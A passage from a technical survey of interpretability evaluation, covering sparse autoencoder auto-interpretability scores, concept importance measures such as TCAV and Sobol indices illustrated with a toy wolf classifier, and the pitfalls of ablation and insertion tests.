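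A test like the one in *SAEBench* would probably miss the mistake. Ten random passages are unlikely to mention anyone called Tom, so the judge would get all 14 right. To expose the mistake, the test needs passages in which "Tom" follows some other word.

A broad description may also fit many latents. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 hand-labelled latents from two language models. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents. Singling out one latent from 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits of information. The labels provide 6.65 bits on average, so someone who knows a latent's label is still about as uncertain as if choosing among seven latents.

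Some of this overlap is harmless, since a model may well track plural nouns in several layers, and latents in different layers should then share a name. But the annotators' notes show that the short labels also hid real differences, with some "plural nouns" latents active in algebra and others in scientific writing. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that the automated descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, are also often broad, even for latents whose vectors point in very different directions.

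McCann proposes a discrimination score to catch this. The score compares each latent with its neighbours, the latents most often active on the same passages. It uses pairs of passages, one that activates only the first latent and one that activates only a neighbour. The score is the fraction of pairs in which the judge, given the first latent's description, rates the first passage as the better match. A description that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5, even if it does well against random text. McCann hasn't tried the score on real latents, and it would need about 32 times as many calls to the judge as ordinary detection.

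### Latents that miss matching text

The opposite problem is a latent that isn't active where it should be. Someone might find a latent whose examples are all harmful requests and use it to detect such requests. But the examples only include text where the latent was active, so they don't show how many harmful requests it misses.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 passages that activate a latent, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten more like them, and ran the new texts through the model. A latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. They gave GPT-4.1-mini only the passages, not a description of the latent, because a bad description would have produced unsuitable texts and made the latent look less sensitive than it was.

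They applied the method to an autoencoder with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B and computed the *SAEBench* score for each latent. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Across all the latents tested, the correlation between sensitivity and the *SAEBench* score was just 0.24.

To check whether the generated texts were at fault, the researchers compared texts that had failed to activate a latent with real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real ones indistinguishable from the latent's examples. Most of the failures therefore seem to be due to the latents rather than the texts.

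Tian and colleagues say that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity. The figure is 6% of the high-scoring latents, which isn't many, although the true share could be larger because the method leaves out rare latents and those that need a long context. That is tolerable for a researcher who wants a general picture of a model, but someone relying on a single latent as an alarm has good reason to test it first. Average sensitivity also falls as autoencoders grow, from 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million.

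One known cause is absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases. A "mathematics" latent may be inactive on algebra because an "algebra" latent covers it. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent that is active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state", which has its own latent. Each latent can have an accurate description, and the odd boundary is visible only when someone compares the two.

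### Good scores from untrained networks

The most surprising objection comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of several sizes, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The random networks had learned nothing, yet in many settings their latents got fuzzing scores similar to those for the trained models, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance in a control condition where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, so the judge wasn't simply approving everything.

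The control suggests that the good scores come from regularity in the token vectors. In a random network, a token normally has the same starting vector every time it appears, and enough of that regularity survives the random layers for an autoencoder to find it. Latents from randomised models include one for "small" and one for "tasks". These are easy to describe, and the descriptions can be accurate, so a good score does not show that the network learned something.

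Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If pᵢ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Measured in bits, a latent active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. Some latents in the trained models had both high entropy and a high score, meaning one description correctly covered many different words. Such latents are much better evidence of learning than a high average score.

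The result has limits. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores clearly separated trained single-layer networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues say their result doesn't mean that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

### What a good score is worth

A judge can also score well without reading the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 latents of GPT-2 small. The site had cut most of the active passages so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive passages) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

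Chen had to reconstruct the marks because the site doesn't store them. Placing the marks on inactive passages at random instead lowers the rule's score to 0.880. There is also little sign that the language models used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Still, nobody can tell from a score of 0.838 how much the description contributed. The *SAEBench* test doesn't have this flaw because its passages have no marks.

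A simple remedy is to run the test again with the descriptions shuffled among the latents. Chen found that, on passages cut at random positions, a commercial judge model's simulation score averaged 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so almost all of that score depends on having the right description.

A good score that survives this control shows that the description helps a reader predict where the latent is active in text that wasn't used to write the description. Lamsiyah and colleagues class this as moderate evidence for a description. They reserve the stronger grade for descriptions that also pass tests with near misses and distinguish the latent from similar ones. This grading seems about right. Scoring against random text is a sensible way to sort a hundred thousand latents, but anyone who plans to base an argument on one of them should run the harder tests.

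Expert judgement gives another reason not to rely on the score alone. Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers sort the 16,384 latents of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, using descriptions from three language models and three kinds of score. In the experts' results, 45% to 51% of the latents were well explained, and most of the rest were noisy, with no coherent pattern in their examples. However, each expert assigned final categories by hand to only about a hundred latents, and classifiers trained on those decisions labelled the others, often badly.

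The researchers compared this with a rule that used fixed cut-offs and no human judgement. On 233 latents they had examined more closely, the rule identified only 10% of the noisy latents and passed 58% of them as well explained. The individual experts' results identified 67% to 87%. The comparison puts the scores at a slight disadvantage, because the cut-offs came from a preliminary filter and stricter ones would presumably have passed fewer noisy latents. The experts' results also missed more of the well-explained latents than the rule did.

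The experts weren't a perfect standard either. Their chance-corrected agreement was between 0.48 and 0.66, and they differed mainly over how strict to be about noise. One of them read the machine's descriptions before looking at the examples, and later changed three verdicts to "well explained". Kim and colleagues attribute the changes to anchoring, the tendency to stick close to the first answer one sees. The two who formed their own view of the examples before reading the descriptions didn't show this bias.

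## Importance: scoring how much the output depends on a concept

Importance scores are meant to separate the concepts a network uses from those it merely detects. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards. A discovery method may need a grass concept to rebuild the activations, even though the network may not use grass to recognise the dog.

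### What importance can mean

Importance can mean a concept's effect on the score for a class or on the final decision. It can also be local, for one input, or global, for a whole class. The table shows how much these choices matter for the toy classifier, whose wolf logit is 3·snow + 1·ears + 0·fence − 2. It gives the effect of setting one concept's score to zero, both in a single photograph that contains all three concepts and across all the photographs classified as "wolf".

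| Effect of removing the concept | Snow | Ears | Fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph: fall in the logit | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| One photograph: change of answer | yes | no | no |
| All "wolf" photographs: average fall in the logit | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All "wolf" photographs: share of answers that change | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who wants to know why a photograph got its answer can ignore the ears, but they matter for understanding what the network computes, because a small contribution might change the answer in a closer case. *CRAFT* checks its importance scores by the change in the logit, while *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the change in accuracy, which changes only when a decision does.

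Local scores help explain individual mistakes. In the *CRAFT* paper, Fel and colleagues examine why a ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and the ski pants of people clearing snow from a driveway.

Combining local scores can also show more about a class than a single average does. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues count how often each concept is the most important one in an image, which they call its prevalence, and compute the network's accuracy on those images, which they call its reliability. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in about 90% of images. A pile of round, yellow objects was the most important in far fewer, and the network classified only 40% of those images correctly.

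### The TCAV score

The best-known global score comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They call the method TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. They designed it for concepts that people choose, such as stripes, but ACE also uses it to rank discovered ones. For an input x, a class k and a concept vector v, the method computes the directional derivative

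S(x) = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v,

where gₖ is the logit for class k. This is the rate at which the logit rises as the activation moves along v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) is positive.

In the toy classifier, the derivative is 3 for snow, 1 for ears and 0 for fence in every photograph, so the TCAV scores are 1, 1 and 0. Snow and ears tie because the score depends only on the sign of each derivative.

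Kim and colleagues defend the score as easy to interpret for a whole class, and note that one could use a measure that accounts for size. *Best of both worlds* (2021) also supports counting signs, because directional derivatives have no scale known in advance. *CEBaB* (2022), which estimates how real-world concepts affect language-processing models, instead uses the raw derivative to measure the size of the effect.

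A score of 0 doesn't distinguish a concept with no effect from one with a negative effect, as *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out. The fence gets 0, and so would a dog collar that lowered the wolf logit by 3. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), however, takes a low score to mean a strong negative effect and a score near 0.5 to mean no consistent effect.

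With real data, the fence's score would probably not be a steady 0, because researchers estimate the vector from a limited number of examples. If the estimate is (0.01, 0, 1), which includes a small snow component, the derivative is 0.03 and the TCAV score is 1. If the error has the opposite sign, the score is 0. Schnoor and colleagues show that extra examples don't fix this for a neutral concept, because they shrink the error but leave it equally likely to be positive or negative.

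Kim and colleagues guard against such accidents by training the vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, each time with different random images for contrast. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. This should catch the fence, because its scores would be a mixture of zeros and ones.

However, *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) found that TCAV's test accepted every concept used as a negative control, such as textures for the class "great white shark" and colours for "apron". The paper's own test compares a concept's score with the scores of vectors trained on shuffled labels, and it accepted none of these controls after correction for multiple tests. But the controls were picked by intuition, and a network might use colour to recognise aprons, so the 100% error rate may overstate TCAV's errors.

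Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing the count of positive signs with the average of Φ(αS(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the function rises. A derivative near zero then counts as about one half. For one choice of α, the result is the probability that the concept raises the class score, given the uncertainty in the vector. This fixes the problem with the fence, but snow and ears still tie because, with enough examples, it becomes nearly certain that both effects are positive, and both scores approach 1.

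### Gradient times input

The size of an effect returns if one multiplies the derivative by the concept score. If uᵢ is the score of concept i and V is the table of concept vectors, then

φᵢ = uᵢ · ∂g(uVᵀ)/∂uᵢ.

For the photograph with all three concepts, this gives 3 for snow, 1 for ears and 0 for fence. In a photograph without ears, the value for ears drops to 0, although the derivative is still 1. That seems right for a local explanation, since an absent concept can't have contributed to the logit.

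In the penultimate layer of a typical classifier, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, as in the toy example. Gradient times input therefore equals the exact fall in the logit from removing a concept, while the derivative alone ranks the concepts the same way for every image. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues prove that gradient times input and three other scores achieve the best possible results in this layer on deletion and insertion tests, which remove or add concepts in order of importance. The proof is a good reason to use these scores in this layer, but they are optimal only by tests that themselves define importance by removal.

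The score is less accurate when the output isn't a weighted sum. Suppose we explain the toy model's probability of "wolf" instead of its logit. With snow and ears present, the probability is 0.88. Gradient times input for snow is 0.31, but removing the snow lowers the probability by 0.61. The probability curve is nearly flat at 0.88, so the gradient underestimates the effect of a large change. *Best of both worlds* raises the same problem, known as gradient saturation, for TCAV's derivative. Gradients can't measure importance for the decision itself, because the answer jumps at one point and is constant elsewhere, so even snow would get a score of zero.

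### Total Sobol indices

*CRAFT* avoids gradients by borrowing from sensitivity analysis, which studies how a calculation's output depends on its inputs. It multiplies each concept score by a random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, rebuilds the activation and records the output Y. After many repetitions, the total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y),

where M₋ᵢ stands for all the masks except the one for concept i. To compute the numerator, hold the other masks fixed, measure how much the output still varies as mask i changes, and average over the settings of the other masks. The index is the share of the variance that involves concept i, alone or in interaction with other concepts.

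For the photograph with all three concepts, the logit is 3M₁ + M₂ − 2, where M₁ is the mask for snow and M₂ the mask for ears. A random number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so snow contributes 9/12 and ears 1/12. The total is 10/12, so the indices are 0.9 for snow, 0.1 for ears and 0 for fence.

Variance squares the effects, so ears get a ninth of snow's index rather than a third. It also discards their sign, so a collar that lowered the logit by 3 would get the same index as snow. Since the index is a share of the variance, it can't be compared across photographs. In a photograph with ears but no snow, ears get an index of 1, even though they still move the logit by only 1.

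When the output is the decision, the indices also depend on the type of mask. If each mask is either 0 or 1, the decision depends only on snow, so the indices are 1 for snow and 0 for ears. If masks can take any value between 0 and 1, as in *CRAFT*, the indices are 0.96 for snow and 0.22 for ears. These add up to more than 1 because the interaction between snow and ears counts towards both. Ears gain importance because a mask can reduce snow to half its value, and then ears can change the decision. But no photograph produces that half value, because the toy's first part outputs snow as either 0 or 1.

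| Score for the photograph with all three concepts | Snow | Ears | Fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV (whole class) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, logit | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total Sobol index, logit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total Sobol index, decision, masks 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total Sobol index, decision, masks from 0 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0 |

### Gradients far from the output

Fel and colleagues argue in the *CRAFT* paper that neural network gradients are noisy, and that TCAV's derivative gets noisier the further the chosen layer is from the output. They claim that Sobol indices identify the important concepts more faithfully, and the paper's deletion and insertion curves support this.

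Pfau and colleagues tested whether gradients predict the effect of real changes to the input. They trained a classifier on images of lymph-node tissue after raising the contrast of the cancerous samples, so that the network could use contrast as a shortcut. To see how much each prediction depended on contrast, they changed each image's contrast by 3% and recorded the difference in the output. TCAV's derivative didn't predict these differences (Kendall's rank correlation −0.09), but taking a step along the concept vector and measuring the change in output predicted them well (0.85).

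The advantage was much smaller on pictures of clothing with altered textures, where the step put 64% of image pairs in the right order, compared with 53% for the derivative and 50% for chance. The comparison is also slightly unfair to TCAV, which was meant to score classes rather than single images.

Researchers who study language models often face a similar choice when they want to know how replacing an internal activation a with a + δ would change an output M. Running the model again gives the true effect, M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution patching estimates it as ∇M · δ. Gradient times input is the same kind of estimate, with δ chosen to remove a concept.

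Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the largest part of attribution patching's error is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. This curvature comes mainly from the layers after the altered activation. In three model families, it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the altered component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Calculating the term directly takes one extra backward pass, and a five-step version cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the correction on the models' own components, but not on sparse autoencoder latents.

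Gradient-based estimates can be accurate in one model and inaccurate in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, estimated and true effects had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, the estimate predicted that changes to direction words would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the true effect was negative. A researcher who relies on gradients should check a sample of the estimates against real interventions in the same model.

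Sobol indices avoid the problem but take a lot of computation, because the usual estimator needs extra runs for every concept. With 25 concepts and the 32 random designs used in *A Holistic Approach*, the estimator needs over 800 runs of the second part of the network per image. With a dictionary of 100,000 latents, it would need over three million runs. This is probably a large part of why gradient methods remain attractive for language models.

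### Concepts that matter only in combination

Suppose ears raise the wolf logit by 2 in snow but lower it by 2 on grass, and half of the photographs in the class show snow. The TCAV score for ears is then 0.5, which counts as no effect in the t-test. Gradient times input gives 2 in the snowy photographs and −2 in the others. Each value is correct for its own photograph, but the average over the class is zero.

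The total Sobol index does detect the effect. If ears contribute ears·(4·snow − 2) to the logit and nothing else varies, their index is 0.25 in a photograph with snow and 1 in a photograph without it. But the index doesn't show which concept the ears combine with. Zhang and Wang note that scores that alter one component at a time have the same limitation. Testing every pair soon becomes impractical, since 1,000 concepts form 499,500 pairs. ConceptSHAP, another score, divides joint effects among the concepts instead.

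### Concepts that always occur together

If every snowy photograph also contained a fence, and no other photograph did, the fence would predict the answer "wolf" perfectly, but the classifier would still ignore it. Schnoor and colleagues distinguish between whether a network encodes a concept and whether it uses that concept. One can test whether the network encodes a concept by predicting the concept from the activations.

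Kim and colleagues tested this distinction with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that had captions written on them. In one training set, the caption always matched the picture, so a network could have relied on either the caption or the picture. In the others, some captions were wrong. The researchers then tested four trained networks on photographs without captions to see what each had learned. The networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, even when the captions had been fully reliable. For cucumbers, how much they relied on the picture varied between networks. TCAV scores closely matched these results, which is good evidence that the method can distinguish use from mere correlation, at least when researchers can separate the two concepts themselves.

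A vector that predicts a concept well can be the wrong one for measuring the concept's effect. Suppose the first number in an activation equals fence plus brightness, and the second equals brightness alone. The best way to detect a fence is to subtract the second number from the first, which gives the vector (1, −1). But adding a fence changes only the first number, so its real direction is (1, 0). If the logit rises by 1 for each unit of the first number and by 2 for each unit of the second, a fence raises the logit by 1, but the derivative along (1, −1) is −1. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports such a case in the image classifier VGG16, where noise in a vector trained to classify "wing" wrongly made the overall sensitivity negative.

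Importance scores for discovered concepts also depend on how the discovery method separates the concepts. If snow and fence always appear together, the vectors (1, 0, 0) for snow and (0, 0, 1) for fence rebuild the activations perfectly, but so do (½, 0, 0) and (½, 0, 1). With the first pair, gradient times input is 3 for snow and 0 for fence. With the second, each vector gets 1.5. People might well label (½, 0, 1) "fence", and the explanation would then misleadingly make fence look important, even though every derivative is correct.

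Something similar may happen in real networks. Bhusal and colleagues used Sobol indices to rank concepts for photographs of rabbits in a ResNet-34. The head ranked first among the concepts found by *CRAFT*, but the fur on the body ranked first among those found by their own method, FACE. FACE adds a penalty to matrix factorisation when the rebuilt activations change the network's predictions. Bhusal and colleagues argue that this brings the concepts closer to what the network uses. The penalty can rule out some bad decompositions, but it wouldn't help us choose between the two pairs of vectors for snow and fence, since both leave every prediction unchanged.

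## Ablation and insertion: testing importance by changing the computation

If an importance ranking is right, removing the top concepts should change the output more than removing the bottom ones. In an ablation or deletion test, researchers remove concepts one at a time, starting with the most important, and plot the output after each step. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds concepts in the same order. With a good ranking, the deletion curve falls quickly and the insertion curve rises quickly.

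### Changing the input

Ghorbani and colleagues edited pictures to test the concepts found by ACE, their clustering method. They adapted two ideas from research on pixel importance. The smallest sufficient concepts are the smallest set of concepts that is enough for the network to predict the class, and the smallest destroying concepts are the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong.

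They took 1,000 new images from the 100 classes they had studied, divided each into segments, and assigned each segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled. They then added or removed concepts in the order of their TCAV scores. Adding the top five brought accuracy to within 80% of its original level, which presumably means it reached 80% of that level. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had got right.

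For comparison, they plotted curves for a random order and for the reverse order. These curves control for the number of concepts removed but not for their size. A concept like zebra skin can cover most of the animal, and painting over most of a picture will probably change the network's answer, however the concept is ranked. Five concepts are also a large share of the total, since ACE starts with 25 clusters per class and discards some of them.

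Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the network could recognize a class from its top concepts without their normal arrangement. They placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image, and made 100 such images per class. The network classified more than 80% of the images correctly for 20 classes, including zebra, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Chance is 0.1%, because the network chooses among 1,000 classes (the paper misprints this as 0.001%).

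The insertion result is stronger evidence than the removal result. A network might fail on a damaged picture for many reasons, but it is unlikely to pick the right class out of 1,000 unless the patches contain what it needs. However, some patches may show a large part of the object, which would make the result weaker evidence that the network ignores how the patches are arranged.

Yeh and colleagues ran a similar insertion test on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They had found four concepts in the network. For each concept, they took the 500 ten-word passages closest to the concept vector and appended five of them, chosen at random, to every test review. Before the insertions, the average score was 0.516, where higher means more positive.

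| Concept | Typical words | Average score after adding its passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, even, never | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, love, character | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.678 |

All four shifts are in the direction the words suggest. But we would expect "wasting my time" to lower the score even without a theory of concepts, so the test would be more informative if it included equally negative passages that lie far from the concept vector.

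The test results also conflicted with ConceptSHAP, Yeh and colleagues' own importance score. ConceptSHAP gave concept 2 a higher value (0.306) than concept 1 (0.280), although adding concept 2's passages changed the output much less. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps detect mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. If so, a concept can matter a lot across the dataset even if adding it to a review has a weak effect.

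### Changing the concept scores

Editing the input changes many things at once, so later tests edit the concept scores instead. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues call these tests C-Deletion and C-Insertion. C-Deletion sets the most important concept's score to 0, rebuilds the activation from the remaining scores, runs the second part of the network, and records the output. It then does the same with the next concept, and so on. The result is the area under the curve, and a lower area is better. C-Insertion starts with every score at 0 and restores them, and a higher area is better. (The paper's main text describes restoring them in increasing order of importance, but its proof starts with the most important.)

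For the toy photograph with snow, ears and a fence, whose wolf logit is 3 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 2, C-Deletion gives these results:

| Order of removal | Logit at the start and after each removal | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, ears, fence | 2, −1, −2, −2 | −3 |
| Ears, snow, fence | 2, 1, −2, −2 | −1 |
| Fence, ears, snow | 2, 2, 1, −2 | 3 |

TCAV gives snow and ears the same score, so it could produce either of the first two orders. Total Sobol indices always put snow first. In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues compared the two scores on more than 100,000 images, and the Sobol ranking gave steeper curves for both deletion and insertion. They found the same when they replaced NMF with PCA and other factorisations. Ties like the one between snow and ears could contribute to TCAV's weaker results, in addition to the noisy gradients discussed earlier.

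These curves test only the order of the concepts. *A Holistic Approach* also tests the sizes of their importance scores, using C-μFidelity. This measure removes random groups of concepts and computes the correlation between the fall in the output and the sum of the removed concepts' scores. For the toy photograph, with one concept removed at a time, the correlation is 1 for gradient times input, 0.97 for the Sobol indices and 0.76 for TCAV.

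A steep curve is less useful for comparing discovery methods, because a method can produce one by putting everything into a single concept. Removing that concept would destroy the prediction at once, but the explanation would be uninformative. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) found something close to this in an example image of a golden retriever, where only one concept contributed notably to the prediction for each method that required concepts to be at right angles. The paper therefore reports that its own unconstrained versions have the steepest fall among methods that avoid this solution.

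Rebuilding the activation also introduces an error, because the concepts never reproduce it exactly. If the true logit is 2 but the rebuilt activation gives 1.5, part of any measured change comes from the rebuilding. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a simple correction for sparse autoencoders, which is to add only the change in the scores to the original activation:

a′ = a + (u′ − u)Vᵀ.

Here u holds the original scores and u′ the edited ones. Whatever the concepts failed to capture stays in place.

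### Why several scores are optimal in the penultimate layer

In the penultimate layer, where the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, we can substitute the concepts for the activation and get

logit = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ, where cᵢ = uᵢ(vᵢ · w).

Here vᵢ is the vector of concept i, w is the vector of weights for the class, and b is a constant. Each concept contributes a fixed amount cᵢ, whichever other concepts are present. Removing any three concepts lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions, so the best three to remove are those with the largest contributions. These include the best two, which include the best one, so a single ranking is optimal at every step.

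This is the core of the theorem in *A Holistic Approach*. Fel and colleagues prove it with matroids, mathematical structures in which taking the best item at each step always produces the best set. Any score that sorts concepts by cᵢ is optimal for both C-Deletion and C-Insertion, and they show that four scores do:

- Gradient times input equals cᵢ.
- Occlusion, the fall in the output when one removes a single concept, also equals cᵢ.
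- Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient as the scores rise from zero to their real values, is proportional to cᵢ.
- RISE, which averages the output over random masks that keep the concept, equals half of cᵢ plus a constant.

The derivative used by TCAV is vᵢ · w, which omits the concept score, so it can rank first a concept that is barely present in the image. The theorem doesn't cover Sobol indices either, since they are proportional to cᵢ² in this layer. They work equally well if every contribution is positive. But because they ignore signs, they may give a high rank to a concept that lowers the logit, and removing that concept early would make the deletion curve rise.

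In this layer, the deletion and insertion values after the same number of steps always add up to the same total, so the insertion curve adds no information to the deletion curve. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) points out a similar redundancy for any layer. If one gradually removes a single concept and then restores it, the insertion curve is the deletion curve in reverse.

The theorem fails in earlier layers because contributions there depend on one another. Suppose the logit is ears + 5·max(snow, ice), and all three concepts are present with a score of 1. The best single concept to remove is ears, which lowers the logit from 6 to 5. The best two to remove are snow and ice, which lower it from 6 to 1. No ranking can achieve both, because one that removes ears first can't remove both snow and ice within two steps. Insertion does provide extra information here, because removing snow alone has no effect,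 but adding it to an empty activation raises the logit by 5.

### What counts as removing a concept

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that deletion tests are unreliable. One of their objections is that nobody knows how to delete a concept. Researchers usually replace it with some baseline value, but the baseline must remove the concept completely without affecting the others. They list what different studies have done:

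| Method | What the test edits | How it removes a concept |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Pixels | Paints them grey |
| MCD | Pixels | Fills the gap with invented content (inpainting) |
| HU-MCD | Pixels | Masks them so that the network largely ignores them |
| CRAFT | Concept scores | Sets them to zero |

Even within activation space, a concept can be removed in several ways. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines erasure strictly, as an edit that sets one concept's strength to zero without changing any other concept's strength. It normally measures strength by the cosine between the activation and the concept vector, but also allows the projection of the activation onto that vector, which is simpler here.

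Suppose the vector for snow is (1, 0), the vector for fence is (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph has scores of 2 for snow and 1 for fence. Its activation is (2.6, 0.8). If the logit is twice the first number plus the second, it equals 2 × 2.6 + 0.8 = 6.

| Edit | New activation | Strength of snow | Strength of fence | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Set the snow score to zero | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 4 |
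| Subtract everything along the snow vector | (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.64 | 5.2 |
| Erase snow and preserve the strength of fence | (0, 2.75) | 0 | 2.2 | 3.25 |

The differences arise because the two vectors overlap and the edits assign the overlap to different concepts. Nothing in the network determines which assignment is correct, so a study that reports the effect of "removing snow" should state which edit it made. A ranking that changes with the edit deserves little trust.

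*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures the side effects directly, using artificial data whose true features are known. It gives the autoencoder an input with one active feature, removes the matching latent, and divides the fall in that feature's output by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means that the edit affected its target about as much as it affected the other features. The paper also describes a bug in which one latent pointed in the opposite direction to its feature, so an attempt to strengthen the feature pushed it below zero, where a ReLU set it to zero. The measured effect was exactly 0, although the latent did affect the output.

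Deletion can also underestimate importance when several latents carry the same concept. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the personas that language models adopt, gives this as a reason not to rely on ablation. It instead uses steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of the latent's vector. But steering with a fixed strength can also produce unnatural activations, so the paper considers only the direction of the effect and whether it is consistent. Another solution would be to delete all the latents that seem to carry the concept, if they can all be found.

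### Activations the network never meets

Kumar and Ahuja's other objection is that deletion may produce inputs or activations unlike any that occur naturally, where a network's behaviour can be unpredictable. Suppose that fences appear only in snowy photographs, and compare two networks:

- logit A = 3·snow + ears − 2
- logit B = 3·snow + ears − 5·fence·(1 − snow) − 2

The extra term in B matters only when there is a fence without snow, which never happens, so the networks give the same output for every photograph. But in a photograph with both, setting snow to zero lowers logit A by 3 and logit B by 8. The drop of 8 correctly measures the effect of the edit, but it is misleading about how B treats real photographs. Someone could exploit this difference deliberately, and Kumar and Ahuja cite a case in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unnatural inputs to hide its dependence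 on undesirable features.

This objection is much weaker for edits in the penultimate layer, because a weighted sum treats natural and unnatural activations the same way. It is more serious for edits to earlier layers and for ACE's grey patches, which pass through the whole network.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews several ablation tests, including ROAR and ROAD. ROAR retrains the network on the edited images, so that a fall in accuracy reflects missing information rather than unfamiliar pictures. But the retrained network may learn to use features that the original one ignored. ROAD fills in the deleted pixels instead of retraining. Its developers had found that the shape of a deleted region can itself reveal the class. For example, a giraffe-shaped grey patch still looks like a giraffe. HU-MCD's masking could have the same problem if the network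 can detect the outline.

Inpainting makes the edited pictures more natural. *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) removed labelled object parts from photographs, either by masking the pixels or by having a generative model fill the gap. The inpainted pictures were closer to the originals than the masked ones were, by a standard measure of the distance between datasets. But the generative model tends to paint what usually belongs in the gap. If one removes the snow around a wolf, it may well paint more snow, and snow will then seem not to matter even if the network being tested relies on it.

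Another option is to replace a concept's activations with real ones from a different image. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) did this with a network that classifies skin lesions and had learned to use sticking plasters as a clue. In 25 images, it gradually replaced the activations in the region of the plaster with average activations from an image of bare skin. The channels that supported the plaster concept became less relevant to the prediction. This is a more meaningful comparison than setting the activations to zero, because it tests what the network would do if it saw skin there.

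Even when replacement values come from real activations, the result can be unrealistic. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both inside it, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the centre. With enough such replacements, some unnatural activations are certain to appear.

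If researchers can't avoid unnatural activations, they can at least try to detect them. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score the answers of language models, records normal activations and calculates how far each edited activation a lies from them:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

Here μ is the mean of the normal activations and Σ describes how they vary. The library flags an activation if D exceeds 2, and treats it as a probable source of error if the edit also produced at least 10% of the original difference in output. The default threshold looks much too low, since a normal activation of 512 numbers would typically have a D of about 23. Comparing D with its range for normal activations would work better.

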